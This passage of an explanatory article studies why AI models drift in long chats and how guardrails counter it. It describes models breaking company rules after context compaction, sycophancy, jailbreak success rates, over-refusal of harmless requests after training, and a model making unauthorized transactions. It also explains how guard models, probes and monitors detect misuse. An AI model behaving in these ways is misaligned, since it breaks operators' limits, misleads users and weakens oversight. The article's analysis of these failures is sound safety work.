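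The intent account probably fits real customers better than it fits the benchmark. For example, "Can you do the same as last time?" is incomplete even if the software joins it to all the customer's other messages, so the assistant has to look up the last order or ask.

### The model's own replies

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked through logs of real conversations for harm from a model's earlier replies, which they call context pollution. In one case, a user had asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing maps of complicated data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model's new code kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. A checking model flagged such carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3 percent. In the flagged replies, GPT-5.2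 had most often kept an earlier assumption or style after the user asked for something else.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This is good evidence that length was not the cause. It is weaker evidence about the total harm, since a mistake can hardly carry over from a reply that has been removed.

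Li and colleagues tested removal more broadly by replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right and wrong answers, 50.9 percent of the failures became successes, but 14.7 percent of the successes became failures. Some of these changes would have happened on any second attempt. But in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing the replies helped much more than regenerating the answer with the history unchanged. Longer filler had the same effect as the single word, again suggesting that content matters more than length.

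Blanking the replies raised the average score across all tasks and models by only 2.7 points, because function calling gained 22.3 points while code lost 13.3. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which splitting had hurt performance and blanked one reply at a time. Of these replacements, 31.5 percent helped, 57.6 percent changed nothing and 10.8 percent did harm. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to the effect of blanking it, so software can't find the harmful replies by their age.

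Removing all replies can also delete information the assistant needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested this on simulated calls to a telecom help desk. With the full history, three models resolved 68.4 to 78.9 percent of the calls. Without the assistant's turns, they resolved none. The results of their diagnostic tools were removed too, so they repeated the same checks until they ran out of steps. In the shop, the only record that the assistant has already refunded the $80 might be in one of its own turns.

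The same study proposes a more selective method, in which a model reads only the user's messages, writes out what the user wants and compares this with the assistant's work. The software can then build a new context from the result. On a full set of 107 database tasks, one small OpenAI model scored 56.1 percent with the full history, 69.2 percent with the assistant's replies removed and 75.7 percent with the rebuilt context. But the method did not beat the full history on the telecom calls.

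The model that writes out the request should not see the assistant's replies. On a small set of hard mathematics problems, adding the analysis to the conversation raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent. When the model could see the replies at this first step, accuracy fell to 40 percent, below the 60 percent reached without the analysis. Telling the model to rely only on what the user had said did not fully restore accuracy.

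Laban and Hayashi give a common piece of advice for a chat that has gone wrong, which is to ask the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then paste the result into a new chat. But the summary may repeat the model's misunderstanding. The user can avoid this risk by rewriting the request by hand or copying out only their own messages.

Experiments with sound, images and video had similar results. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), removing earlier replies improved the accuracy of all six video models, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) had two Qwen models apply an earlier question to new media. They could recall the question 96.8 and 99.8 percent of the time but answered it correctly only 81.8 and 84.1 percent. Restating the question raised accuracy to 95.2 and 96.4 percent.

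### Drift and weaker safeguards in long chats

A long chat can also make a model agree too readily with the user's opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. For example, each time a customer insists that the shop promised a refund, the claim appears in the context again. If the assistant half agrees, its reply repeats the claim in another form.

The earlier experiments with repeated assertions and inserted remarks show how drift could happen and why well-known facts might resist it. But none of them followed a person arguing for a view over a long conversation, so they don't show how often drift happens in ordinary use.

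Safe behavior can also weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, a user who mentions suicidal intent early in a chat gets a referral to a crisis hotline, but much later in the same chat could get a reply that the safeguards should have prevented. The statement gives no figure for how often this happened.

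OpenAI has since reported more than 95 percent reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training the model to notice warning signs that build up over a chat. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

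These are the company's own tests, and the May figures don't include the success rates before and after. An improvement of 50 percent could mean going from 40 to 60 percent, which leaves a failure rate of 40 percent, or from 60 to 90, which leaves 10 percent. The tests also used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT fails in everyday conversations.

The May changes also make more use of the history. A question that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, which is also one reason some filters judge whole sessions. Deleting old turns to keep the context clean would remove those signs. OpenAI now has a model write short, factual "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, which ChatGPT sees only when there is a serious safety concern.

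### Rules lost in a summary

Long sessions eventually become too large or too expensive to send to the model in full. The software then replaces the older turns with a short summary, a step called context compaction. A summary written to help the model continue the task can leave out standing rules because they are old and unrelated to the current step.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested models in simulated sessions that began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that broke the rule. Chen counted a violation only if the model issued the forbidden command, for example by sending an email to an outside address. Chen ran nine such tasks three times for each combination of seven models and seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition.

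No model broke the rule when it was visible in the full history. The violation rate was 30 percent after compaction and 47 percent with no rule, so the summaries removed much, but not all, of the rule's effect. Rates after compaction varied widely by model: DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59 percent of runs, GPT-5.4-mini in 41 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 4 percent and GLM-5.1 in none.

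Chen points out that DeepSeek's 59 percent is higher than its 37 percent with no rule, and suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But each figure comes from only 27 runs, and the difference is reversed in the pooled results.

The type of rule made a large difference. Since the rate with the full history was zero, each figure below, in percent, is also the increase caused by compaction:

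| Rule | Type | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Company rule | 67 |
| Send no email outside the company | Company rule | 62 |
| Make no purchase above $100 | Company rule | 43 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Company rule | 43 |
| Work only in the approved server region | Company rule | 33 |
| Don't delete production data | Safety norm | 14 |
| Don't read a secret login key | Safety norm | 10 |
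| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | Safety norm | 0 |
| Don't switch off security logs | Safety norm | 0 |

The company rules average 50 percent and the safety norms average 6 percent. Models often refuse to disclose a social security number without being told to, because of their training. But a model can't learn from training that a particular company limits purchases to $100, so that rule stops affecting the model once it leaves the context. The shop's $100 refund limit is the same kind of rule, and a safety test that covers only dangerous actions would not detect its loss.

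### Tracing violations to the summary

Chen had a judge model check whether each summary still contained the rule. The violation rate was 0 percent when the summary kept the rule and 38 percent when it didn't. Some of these runs included text designed to interfere with the summary, but the rates were almost the same in 81 episodes of ordinary compaction, at 0 and 40 percent.

Chen tested this more directly by editing the summaries. GLM-5.1 followed the rule in every run with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Length therefore didn't cause the violations here, but it may matter in longer sessions. Chen cites a 2026 study by Gamage in which prohibitions became less effective as a conversation grew, which Gamage attributed to attention dilution.

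A model that handles its own summaries well might be good at keeping rules in them or good at behaving without them. To separate the two, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the violation rate on the five company rules, in percent, with 15 runs in each cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
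| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the rules in only 7 percent of runs with its own summaries but in 53 percent with DeepSeek's or Claude's. Its good result in the main test came mostly from the summaries it wrote. Chen's conclusion that the summariser causes the failure, not the acting model, is a little too strong, because DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93 percent of runs when DeepSeek acted and 33 percent when Claude did. Even so, a company that uses a cheaper model to write its summaries can't rely on tests of the main model alone.

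Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88 to 23 percent and raised violations from 7 to 28 percent. The main test also used a tight limit, so its 30 percent may be too high for more generous settings. But repeated compaction increased violations, which reached 78 percent after four rounds. Rules were also broken with a ready-made summariser from LangMem, a library for giving agents memory. DeepSeek broke them in 95 percent of 20 runs and GLM in 70 percent.

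Where a rule is stored also matters. Many programs never summarise the system message, and rules placed there survived in every run. When the same rules came from a user's instruction, a stored memory or a tool result, violations rose by 50, 45 and 33 points respectively. A refund policy that the assistant retrieves during the chat enters the context as a tool result, so it is at risk even if the system message is never summarised.

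### Re-inserting the rules

Chen tested a remedy called constraint pinning, which keeps the rules out of the summary. The software stores them separately, word for word, puts them back into the context after every compaction, and checks that they are still there. This brought violations back to 0 percent in all seven models. The stored rule took up about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token history.

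A repeated prohibition could make a model too cautious, so Chen also tested permitted requests, such as a purchase below the limit. With the rule pinned, three models completed 99 percent of these requests, compared with 90 percent when the rule was somewhere in the full history. Adding 15 irrelevant rules to the pinned one caused no violations either.

Pinning works only for rules that can be written down and quoted word for word, and a pinned rule can go out of date. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, the software has to replace the stored text, or it will keep restoring the old policy. A pinned rule is also still just part of the context, so a model can fail to follow it.

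A summary can lose facts as well as rules, and pinning the policy doesn't protect the facts. If a customer admitted early on that the kettle really came six weeks ago and the summary left that out, the assistant could still approve the refund, even with the full text of the 30-day rule in its context.

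## Steadier models and the case for outside checks

A model can still fail to follow a pinned rule, so developers also try to make the model steadier or its context less distracting.

### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a piece of distracting text. It uses pairs of prompts: a clean question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with the options 4 and 5, and the same question with an added cue, such as a remark that a maths expert usually picks 5. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the method. In the first, the model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers fine-tune it to give that same answer to the prompt with the cue, so nobody has to write target answers. The second penalises the squared distance between the hidden states that the two prompts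 produce, over the closing tokens that both prompts share.

The researchers applied both versions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested it on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. All figures are percentages:

| | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
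| Wrong suggestions resisted | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Training on answers nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. These requests deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The test also used only 105 harmless requests, and Irpan and colleagues left out the examples that developers normally add to prevent overcautious refusals.

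A later version has the model practise on its own mistakes. In Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, the model writes a fresh answer to the prompt with the cue at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, scores each token yₜ:

δₜ = log p(yₜ | prompt with cue, earlier tokens) − log p₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

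A large positive δₜ means that the token is likely mainly because of the cue, and training makes it less likely. Across three open models, the new method reduced the rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 15.4 to 8.1 percent, while the older method reduced it to 11.2 percent. The new method also avoided most of the older one's side effects, which included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test. The new method stopped about 99 percent of attacks by a model trained to break it. The older method's result is unclear, because it is reported as stopping 87 percent of attacks in the paper's abstract but as letting 87 percent succeed in the introduction.

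Two matching answers can both be wrong. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) proves this with a reward that gives 1 whenever the answers to two versions of a question match. A model that always gives the same wrong answer earns the full reward, so the study rewards agreement only when the answers are correct. Irpan and colleagues dealt with the problem by keeping only prompts that the model already handled safely without the jailbreak. When the starting model is bad, consistency training can make it worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that were already sycophantic. Gupta, Zhang and Jin report in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) that those models became more sycophantic.

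### Correct hints lose influence too

Gupta and colleagues trained two small open models with four kinds of consistency training, then tested them with both correct and wrong hints. Before training, either kind of hint changed the answer more than half the time on questions the models got wrong by themselves. After training, both did so far less often, and the correct hints lost about as much influence as the wrong ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from pruning a model. The pruned model changed its answers less often after misleading claims but also after helpful ones, including claims from outside sources.

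Gupta and colleagues define a hint as containing no valid evidence, so a model that ignores all hints satisfies contextual invariance perfectly. But real remarks usually contain some evidence. A customer who writes "I think you have the wrong delivery date" is often right, and the shop would not want an assistant that had learned to disregard corrections.

The training's effectiveness also depended on the hint's position. During training, the hint had always come before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. Varying the position in training helped with hints at the end, but in the Llama model it halved the benefit for hints at the front. Resetting a few attention heads to the values they had without the hint corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, so the mechanism that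 carries hints to the answer was still active after training.

Balanced training data may give better results. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) used reinforcement learning with cues that were right as often as they were wrong, so following them brought no advantage. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model became more accurate when the cue was misleading and performed as well as before when it was correct. Training the model to resist claims that most people agree on an answer also helped it resist appeals to authority.

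To make a model less sensitive to phrasing, developers can train it on several wordings of each task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* found that for 57 percent of the trained parameters, at least two wordings pushed in opposite directions. When the whole model was trained, resolving these conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation across wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. A consistency penalty helped only on tasks like those in training.

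Most of this work concerns short cues or rewordings, so its success may not carry over to a long, irrelevant chat history. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which covers distracting passages, reports that models rewarded for using the relevant text got distracted less often in their reasoning and answered more accurately than models rewarded only for correct answers.

### Ranking instructions by source

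In 2024 Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed an instruction hierarchy for models to follow when instructions conflict. The system message comes first, the user's messages second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a level for developers between the system and the user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy in terms of sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that the instructions at level i allow. Starting from the top,

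Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is left, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the shop's system message forbids refunds above $100. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the acceptable replies narrow to those that are in French and keep to the limit. If a customer demands a $140 refund, no reply can satisfy both the demand and the rule, so the model should disregard the demand.

To train this behavior, Guo and colleagues wrote tasks with a high-ranking rule, a blank for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys the rule. An attacking model fills in the blank and revises the message based on whether the attack worked. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model under training for responses that pass the check. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent, and its resistance to human attackers rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent.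 Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 percent. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in comparisons of ordinary chat quality fell slightly, from 71 to 66 percent.

By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed a score of 99.99 percent on the company's own hierarchy tests. Two months earlier, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) had called the hierarchy brittle, citing evaluations of commercial models from 2024 and 2025.

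Some difficulties come from the ranking itself. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on the conversation. The same email can be plain information in one conversation and an implied order to share confidential details in another. Agents may also draw on more sources than the few fixed roles can rank, a problem that *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) addresses. Finally, the ranking applies only to instructions. The refused toaster refund doesn't tell the assistant to do anything, so the hierarchy gives the assistant no reason to disregard it.

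### Voting

A shop can leave the model alone and ask it several times. Suppose three answers are independent and each is right 80 percent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time. For any probability p, the formula is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Repetition can't help when every run includes the same misleading text, as in the earlier loyalty-scheme example. If that text makes all three answers wrong in one conversation out of five, the majority answer is right only 80 percent of the time, no better than a single answer.

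Real results fall between these extremes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a 17.9-point gain on school mathematics problems from sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer. But when *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) combined trading predictions from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, the majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with the 64.9 percent expected if their errors had been independent. The errors had a correlation ρ of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2ρ) = 1.03 independent votes.

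More votes can't remove a shared error. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as votes are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each vote more likely to be wrong than right. If a long chat history has this effect in 12 percent of conversations, about 12 percent of the decisions will still be wrong after a thousand votes. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), in which models predicted how people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99 percent of the voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one.

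Rewording the question between runs at least varies part of the context. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had models label texts and took the majority over several wordings of the instructions. With ten wordings, agreement reached 0.95, though according to the study this does not necessarily make the labels more correct. Stability can also take many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6 percent of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95 percent.

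Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. When several models got a question wrong, an average of 87 percent of them chose the same wrong option. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was equivalent to only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes.

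But these are mostly shared misconceptions. The changes that Zhang and colleagues measured after adding nonsense text were almost uncorrelated between models. A vote among different models could therefore cancel many of the changes that irrelevant text causes, though it can't correct a misconception they all share.

### Sending less context

The software can also remove irrelevant text before the model reads it. *SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) uses a coding model's own hidden states to decide which lines of a tool's output to keep. On a long-context test, it cut the text by 30 percent and raised one model's accuracy by 2.2 points.

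The gain depends on which text is removed. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) removed old reasoning from agents that work with images. Selective removal cut 57.81 percent of the reasoning and raised accuracy from 48.81 to 50.34 percent, but random removal lowered it to 41.95 percent.

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) found that models also attend to outdated facts that their answers don't use, so attention weights are an unreliable guide to which parts of the context matter. Allchin instead hid parts of the context and checked whether the answer changed. On a task with several steps, a selector trained on attention weights succeeded in 36 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the training run, while one trained on the results of hiding text succeeded in at least 99 percent in every run.

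A selector can also remove something the model needs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports occasional losses of important information and slightly lower accuracy. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026), replacing a model's rough work with short outcomes lowered its mathematics scores by 8.76 percent on average. If an outcome left out the real conclusion, the model could no longer recover it.

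The shop can avoid part of this problem by looking up facts instead of selecting text. Its software can take the price and delivery date from the order database and give the model only those facts, the policy and the customer's latest message. This removes the toaster argument, but it also removes anything important the customer said earlier that isn't in the database.

### The argument for an outside check

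All four methods can help, but none of them guarantees that the assistant will never refund more than $100. The argument for guardrails starts from this gap:

1. There are too many possible contexts to test.
2. Training and reasoning make flips rarer without ending them.
3. Some limits must hold every time.
4. Those limits therefore need a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

Passing a test gives little information about rare failures. After n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. Ten thousand tests without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.03 percent, or 300 failures in a million requests. This bound holds only if the test contexts resemble the real ones. Short nonsense passages, for example, were a poor guide to the effects of long ones.

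The number of contexts doesn't make the point by itself, because nobody can test every number in a program that compares a refund with $100 either. But anyone can read that comparison and see that it covers every number, and no one can yet check a large language model this way.

There is good evidence that flips persist. Zhang and colleagues found them in every model they tested, and more reasoning did not remove the worst losses. Newer models still make related mistakes. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar resources. Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8 percent of the relevant tests, down from 38.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Written instructions on when to ask for the user's approval reduced Astra's rate to 4.3 percent. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't describe everyday use, but they do show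 that an instruction to ask first is weaker than a payment system that blocks unapproved transactions.

Whether a limit must hold every time depends on how much harm a violation would do. A shop could survive an occasional $140 refund, but perhaps not the deletion of its customer database.

### Objections

Better models weaken the claim that flips will remain common enough to worry about. Hua and colleagues showed that scoring errors had exaggerated part of the problem, and Astra's scores suggest that training is removing much of the rest. But a score of 99.99 percent still means 100 failures in a million attempts, and a determined attacker can try repeatedly. In a separate test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent against Astra, down from 27.0 percent against Sol. If the attempts were independent, a success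 rate of only 0.6 percent per attempt would produce Astra's result. OpenAI says that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model will respect every restriction. It also monitors all of Astra's external use of tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

The expense of checks, and the good outputs they block, leave the evidence about models untouched. They bear on whether a limit is worth enforcing every time. For limits that a shop could afford to break occasionally, a check pays for itself if

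f × r × L > k + w × h

where f is the share of outputs that break the limit, r the share of those that the check catches, L the loss from each, k the cost of running the check once, w the share of all outputs that it wrongly blocks, and h the harm from each wrongful block. Suppose one refund decision in a thousand exceeds the limit by $40. A perfect check then saves 4 cents per decision. A comparison in ordinary code costs almost nothing and blocks no valid refund, so it is worth having. A guard model that costs 1 cent and wrongly blocks 1 percent of decisions, at $5 each, costs 6 cents and isn't. A better main model makes f smaller and so strengthens this objection, but mostly against expensive checks. Steadier models can also cost something in wrongful refusals, as the Gemini experiment showed.

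An outside check can fail and still help a model that can't guarantee a limit, as long as it fails in different cases. If the model breaks a limit in 1 percent of cases and the check independently misses 1 percent of violations, one violation gets through in every ten thousand cases. If the check misses every violation the model commits, it doesn't help. A guard model that reads the same conversation may share the main model's mistakes, just as three votes based on the same misleading chat do.

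### Exact limits and judged limits

The case for outside checks is strongest for exact limits, such as "no refund above $100", which a program can test without interpreting language. The program only compares the refund amount with the limit, so the rest of the conversation can't change the result of the comparison.

An exact check still enforces only the rule its author wrote. If the rule applies to each payment separately, the assistant can refund $140 as two payments of $70, so the rule has to cover the total refunded for the order. The check also needs reliable data. To enforce the 30-day period, it should read the delivery date from the order database. If it uses a date that the assistant copied from the conversation, a customer's false claim can pass even when the check is otherwise correct.

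Harmful advice is different because the harm depends on what the advice means and who receives it. A list of forbidden words would block a pharmacist's question about overdoses and miss a dangerous suggestion in ordinary language. Guo and colleagues left tasks such as jailbreaks out of training because a program can't grade them objectively. A person or another model has to judge limits like these, and a model's judgment can change with the context. The case for an additional check still applies, but the check can't guarantee that the limit will hold every time.

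Many decisions include some parts that require judgment and others that don't. Deciding whether a kettle arrived faulty takes judgment, but looking up the price the customer paid does not. The shop can let the assistant assess the fault, send doubtful cases to a colleague, and have the payment system reject anything above $100. The assistant may still misjudge the fault, but the $100 limit caps the cost of each mistake.

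## Input and output filters

Some of the filters that label incoming and outgoing messages are a few lines of ordinary code, and others are large language models. The code filters are cheap, fast and predictable but can't judge meaning, so companies often run them before the more expensive language-model filters.

### Pattern rules and redaction

The simplest filter searches the text for fixed patterns. For example, it can replace every run of 16 digits in a customer's message with "card number removed" before the main model reads it. This is called redaction, and because the rest of the message stays, the customer still gets an answer. If the shop's parcel numbers also have 16 digits, the rule will delete those too. Real card numbers end in a check digit, and testing it removes most of the false matches because a random number passes only one time in ten.

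A rule gives the same result for the same string regardless of the rest of the conversation, and a company can add one in minutes. QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), the summary of a talk by Airbnb engineer Weiping Peng, describes a system that combines rules with models. Fixed code cleans up each message before any model reads it, and trained classifiers then check the customer's messages and the agent's drafts. When a new problem appears, the team can start with a blocklist pattern, move on to a prompted model and train a classifier later.

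A chatbot can cause harm that no keyword list would catch. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2026), two researchers give the example of a chatbot that avoids every banned phrase but still tells a paranoid user, "I understand why you feel everyone is against you."

### Trained classifiers

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a classifier, in which developers collect thousands of texts labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the differences between the two groups. It is fast and cheap to run, but developers have to retrain it whenever the policy changes.

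Many newer classifiers are cut-down language models. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes one that keeps only the first 18 layers of a 32-layer model, because simple tests detected violations better at layer 18 than at the final layer. In this classifier, outputs for 14 harm categories replace the part that predicts the next token. It gives each category a score between 0 and 1 without writing any text, and one message can score high on several categories, such as fraud and illegal activities.

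A group of language models labelled part of the training data. Their labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators on 88 percent of requests and 83 percent of responses. A classifier that copied these labels perfectly would therefore differ from the human majority on about one request in eight and one response in six.

### A guard model at work

A guard model can read the policy directly. Suppose the shop's policy says: "Flag requests for another customer's personal details. Do not flag customers asking about their own orders." A customer writes: "My sister ordered the kettle for me. Which address did you send it to?" The software puts the policy and the conversation into a prompt and asks the guard model for a one-word verdict, "unsafe" or "safe".

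Suppose the guard model gives "unsafe" a logit of 4.1 and "safe" a logit of 4.9. Considering only these two tokens, the gap and the probability are

g = z(unsafe) − z(safe) = 4.1 − 4.9 = −0.8

p(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) = 0.31

If the software takes the more likely word, the message passes. The shop can instead flag every message with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.2. This message would then go to a colleague. Expressed as a logit gap, that threshold is log(0.2 / 0.8), or about −1.4.

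Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes a small guard model that works this way, with the policy phrased as a yes-or-no question. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, also takes its verdict and confidence from the first token. It then writes an explanation only if the operator wants one, such as for an audit.

Some guard models reason in writing before they give a verdict, which makes the threshold much less useful. The reasoning usually determines the verdict before the model states it, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. Ovalle and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with Iris on harmful requests. The two had nearly the same F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, at 88.5 percent for DeepSeek and 88.8 for Iris. But when each model could flag at most 5 percent of safe requests,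 Iris caught 78.6 percent of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6 percent.

This was the developers' own benchmark, and they had trained Iris on their policy, while DeepSeek was given the policy in a prompt. On public benchmarks filtered to fit the policy, the best reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris at the default settings.

### Fixed categories and policies supplied at run time

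Early guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard (2023), came with a built-in list of harms. YuFeng-XGuard's default list has 28 categories, from drug crimes to unqualified legal advice, but none covers an assistant that promises a refund above the shop's limit. The lists also differ. When Ovalle and colleagues had two models compare the labels in public benchmarks with their own policy, both models flagged a conflict in about 16 percent of the items.

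OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy and a piece of content as input and reasons about whether the content violates the policy. A gaming forum can use it to find posts about cheating, and a review site can use it to find fake reviews. A company can change the rule by editing the policy text. OpenAI recommends this approach for new or subtle harms, for cases with few labelled examples, and for cases where an explained decision matters more than a fast one.

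The approach can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and its reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, an internal version of the tool used as much as 16 percent of all computing. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the reasoning model reviews, and sometimes runs the review in the background so that users don't wait.

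Later models make different compromises:

- Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0* (2026) answers only yes or no, and has fewer than 4 billion parameters.
- *AdaGuard* (2026) takes numbered rules and names the ones a conversation violates. It puts the policy in the system message and marks off the conversation as untrusted. Its accuracy was 89.30 percent on one benchmark and 71.82 percent on another, so a good score on one set of policies says little about the next.
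- *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges the rules in an editable tree and decides in 58 milliseconds on average, or 240 for the full process. In tests inside a working agent, its permission check was faster than a language model acting as judge, but the agent completed fewer of its normal tasks.

The division between fixed and run-time policies is not strict. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama Guard and similar models can also take a written policy, and YuFeng-XGuard lets operators add or narrow categories at run time. Fixed categories also remain in use. Iris returned to them in November 2026 to avoid processing a long policy with every message. A written policy suits the shop because its rules are specific to it and may change next month. A company searching millions of logs for the same few harms has more reason to train a classifier.

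### Probes inside the main model

A probe is a small classifier that reads the main model's hidden states instead of its text. The simplest kind, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe it, gives a text of n tokens the score

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the hidden state at token j in one layer and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. A sigmoid, the same function that turned the logit gap into a probability above, converts f plus a constant into a number between 0 and 1, and the software compares this with a threshold.

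Probes add little computation because the main model has already computed the hidden states. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

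Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best ones performed about as well as a prompted Gemini model. They then combined the two in a system that allows messages with probe scores below one threshold, flags those above a second, and sends only those in between to the language model. With about 8 percent of messages going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the model alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

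Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe that updates its score at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent of harmless sessions in a separate sample. At that threshold, it detected 93.1 percent of the harmful passages in test sessions, compared with 72.7 percent for Kimi K3 reading the text. They had trained the probe on more than a million labelled passages, which may explain part of its lead over Kimi K3, a general-purpose model. Running the probe on one extra graphics chip slowed the main model's output by 0.6 percent.

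Running a probe requires access to the model's hidden states, so a company that uses a closed model through an API has to rely on the provider's probes or use text filters.

### Input, output or both

An input filter can stop a request before it reaches the main model. But the filter has to assess the request without the model's answer, so it may block a question that the model would have refused or answered harmlessly. An output filter assesses what the model wrote. Unless it also has access to the question, it can't assess a reply such as "Yes, you can take both together", which might be about two vitamins or two dangerous medicines.

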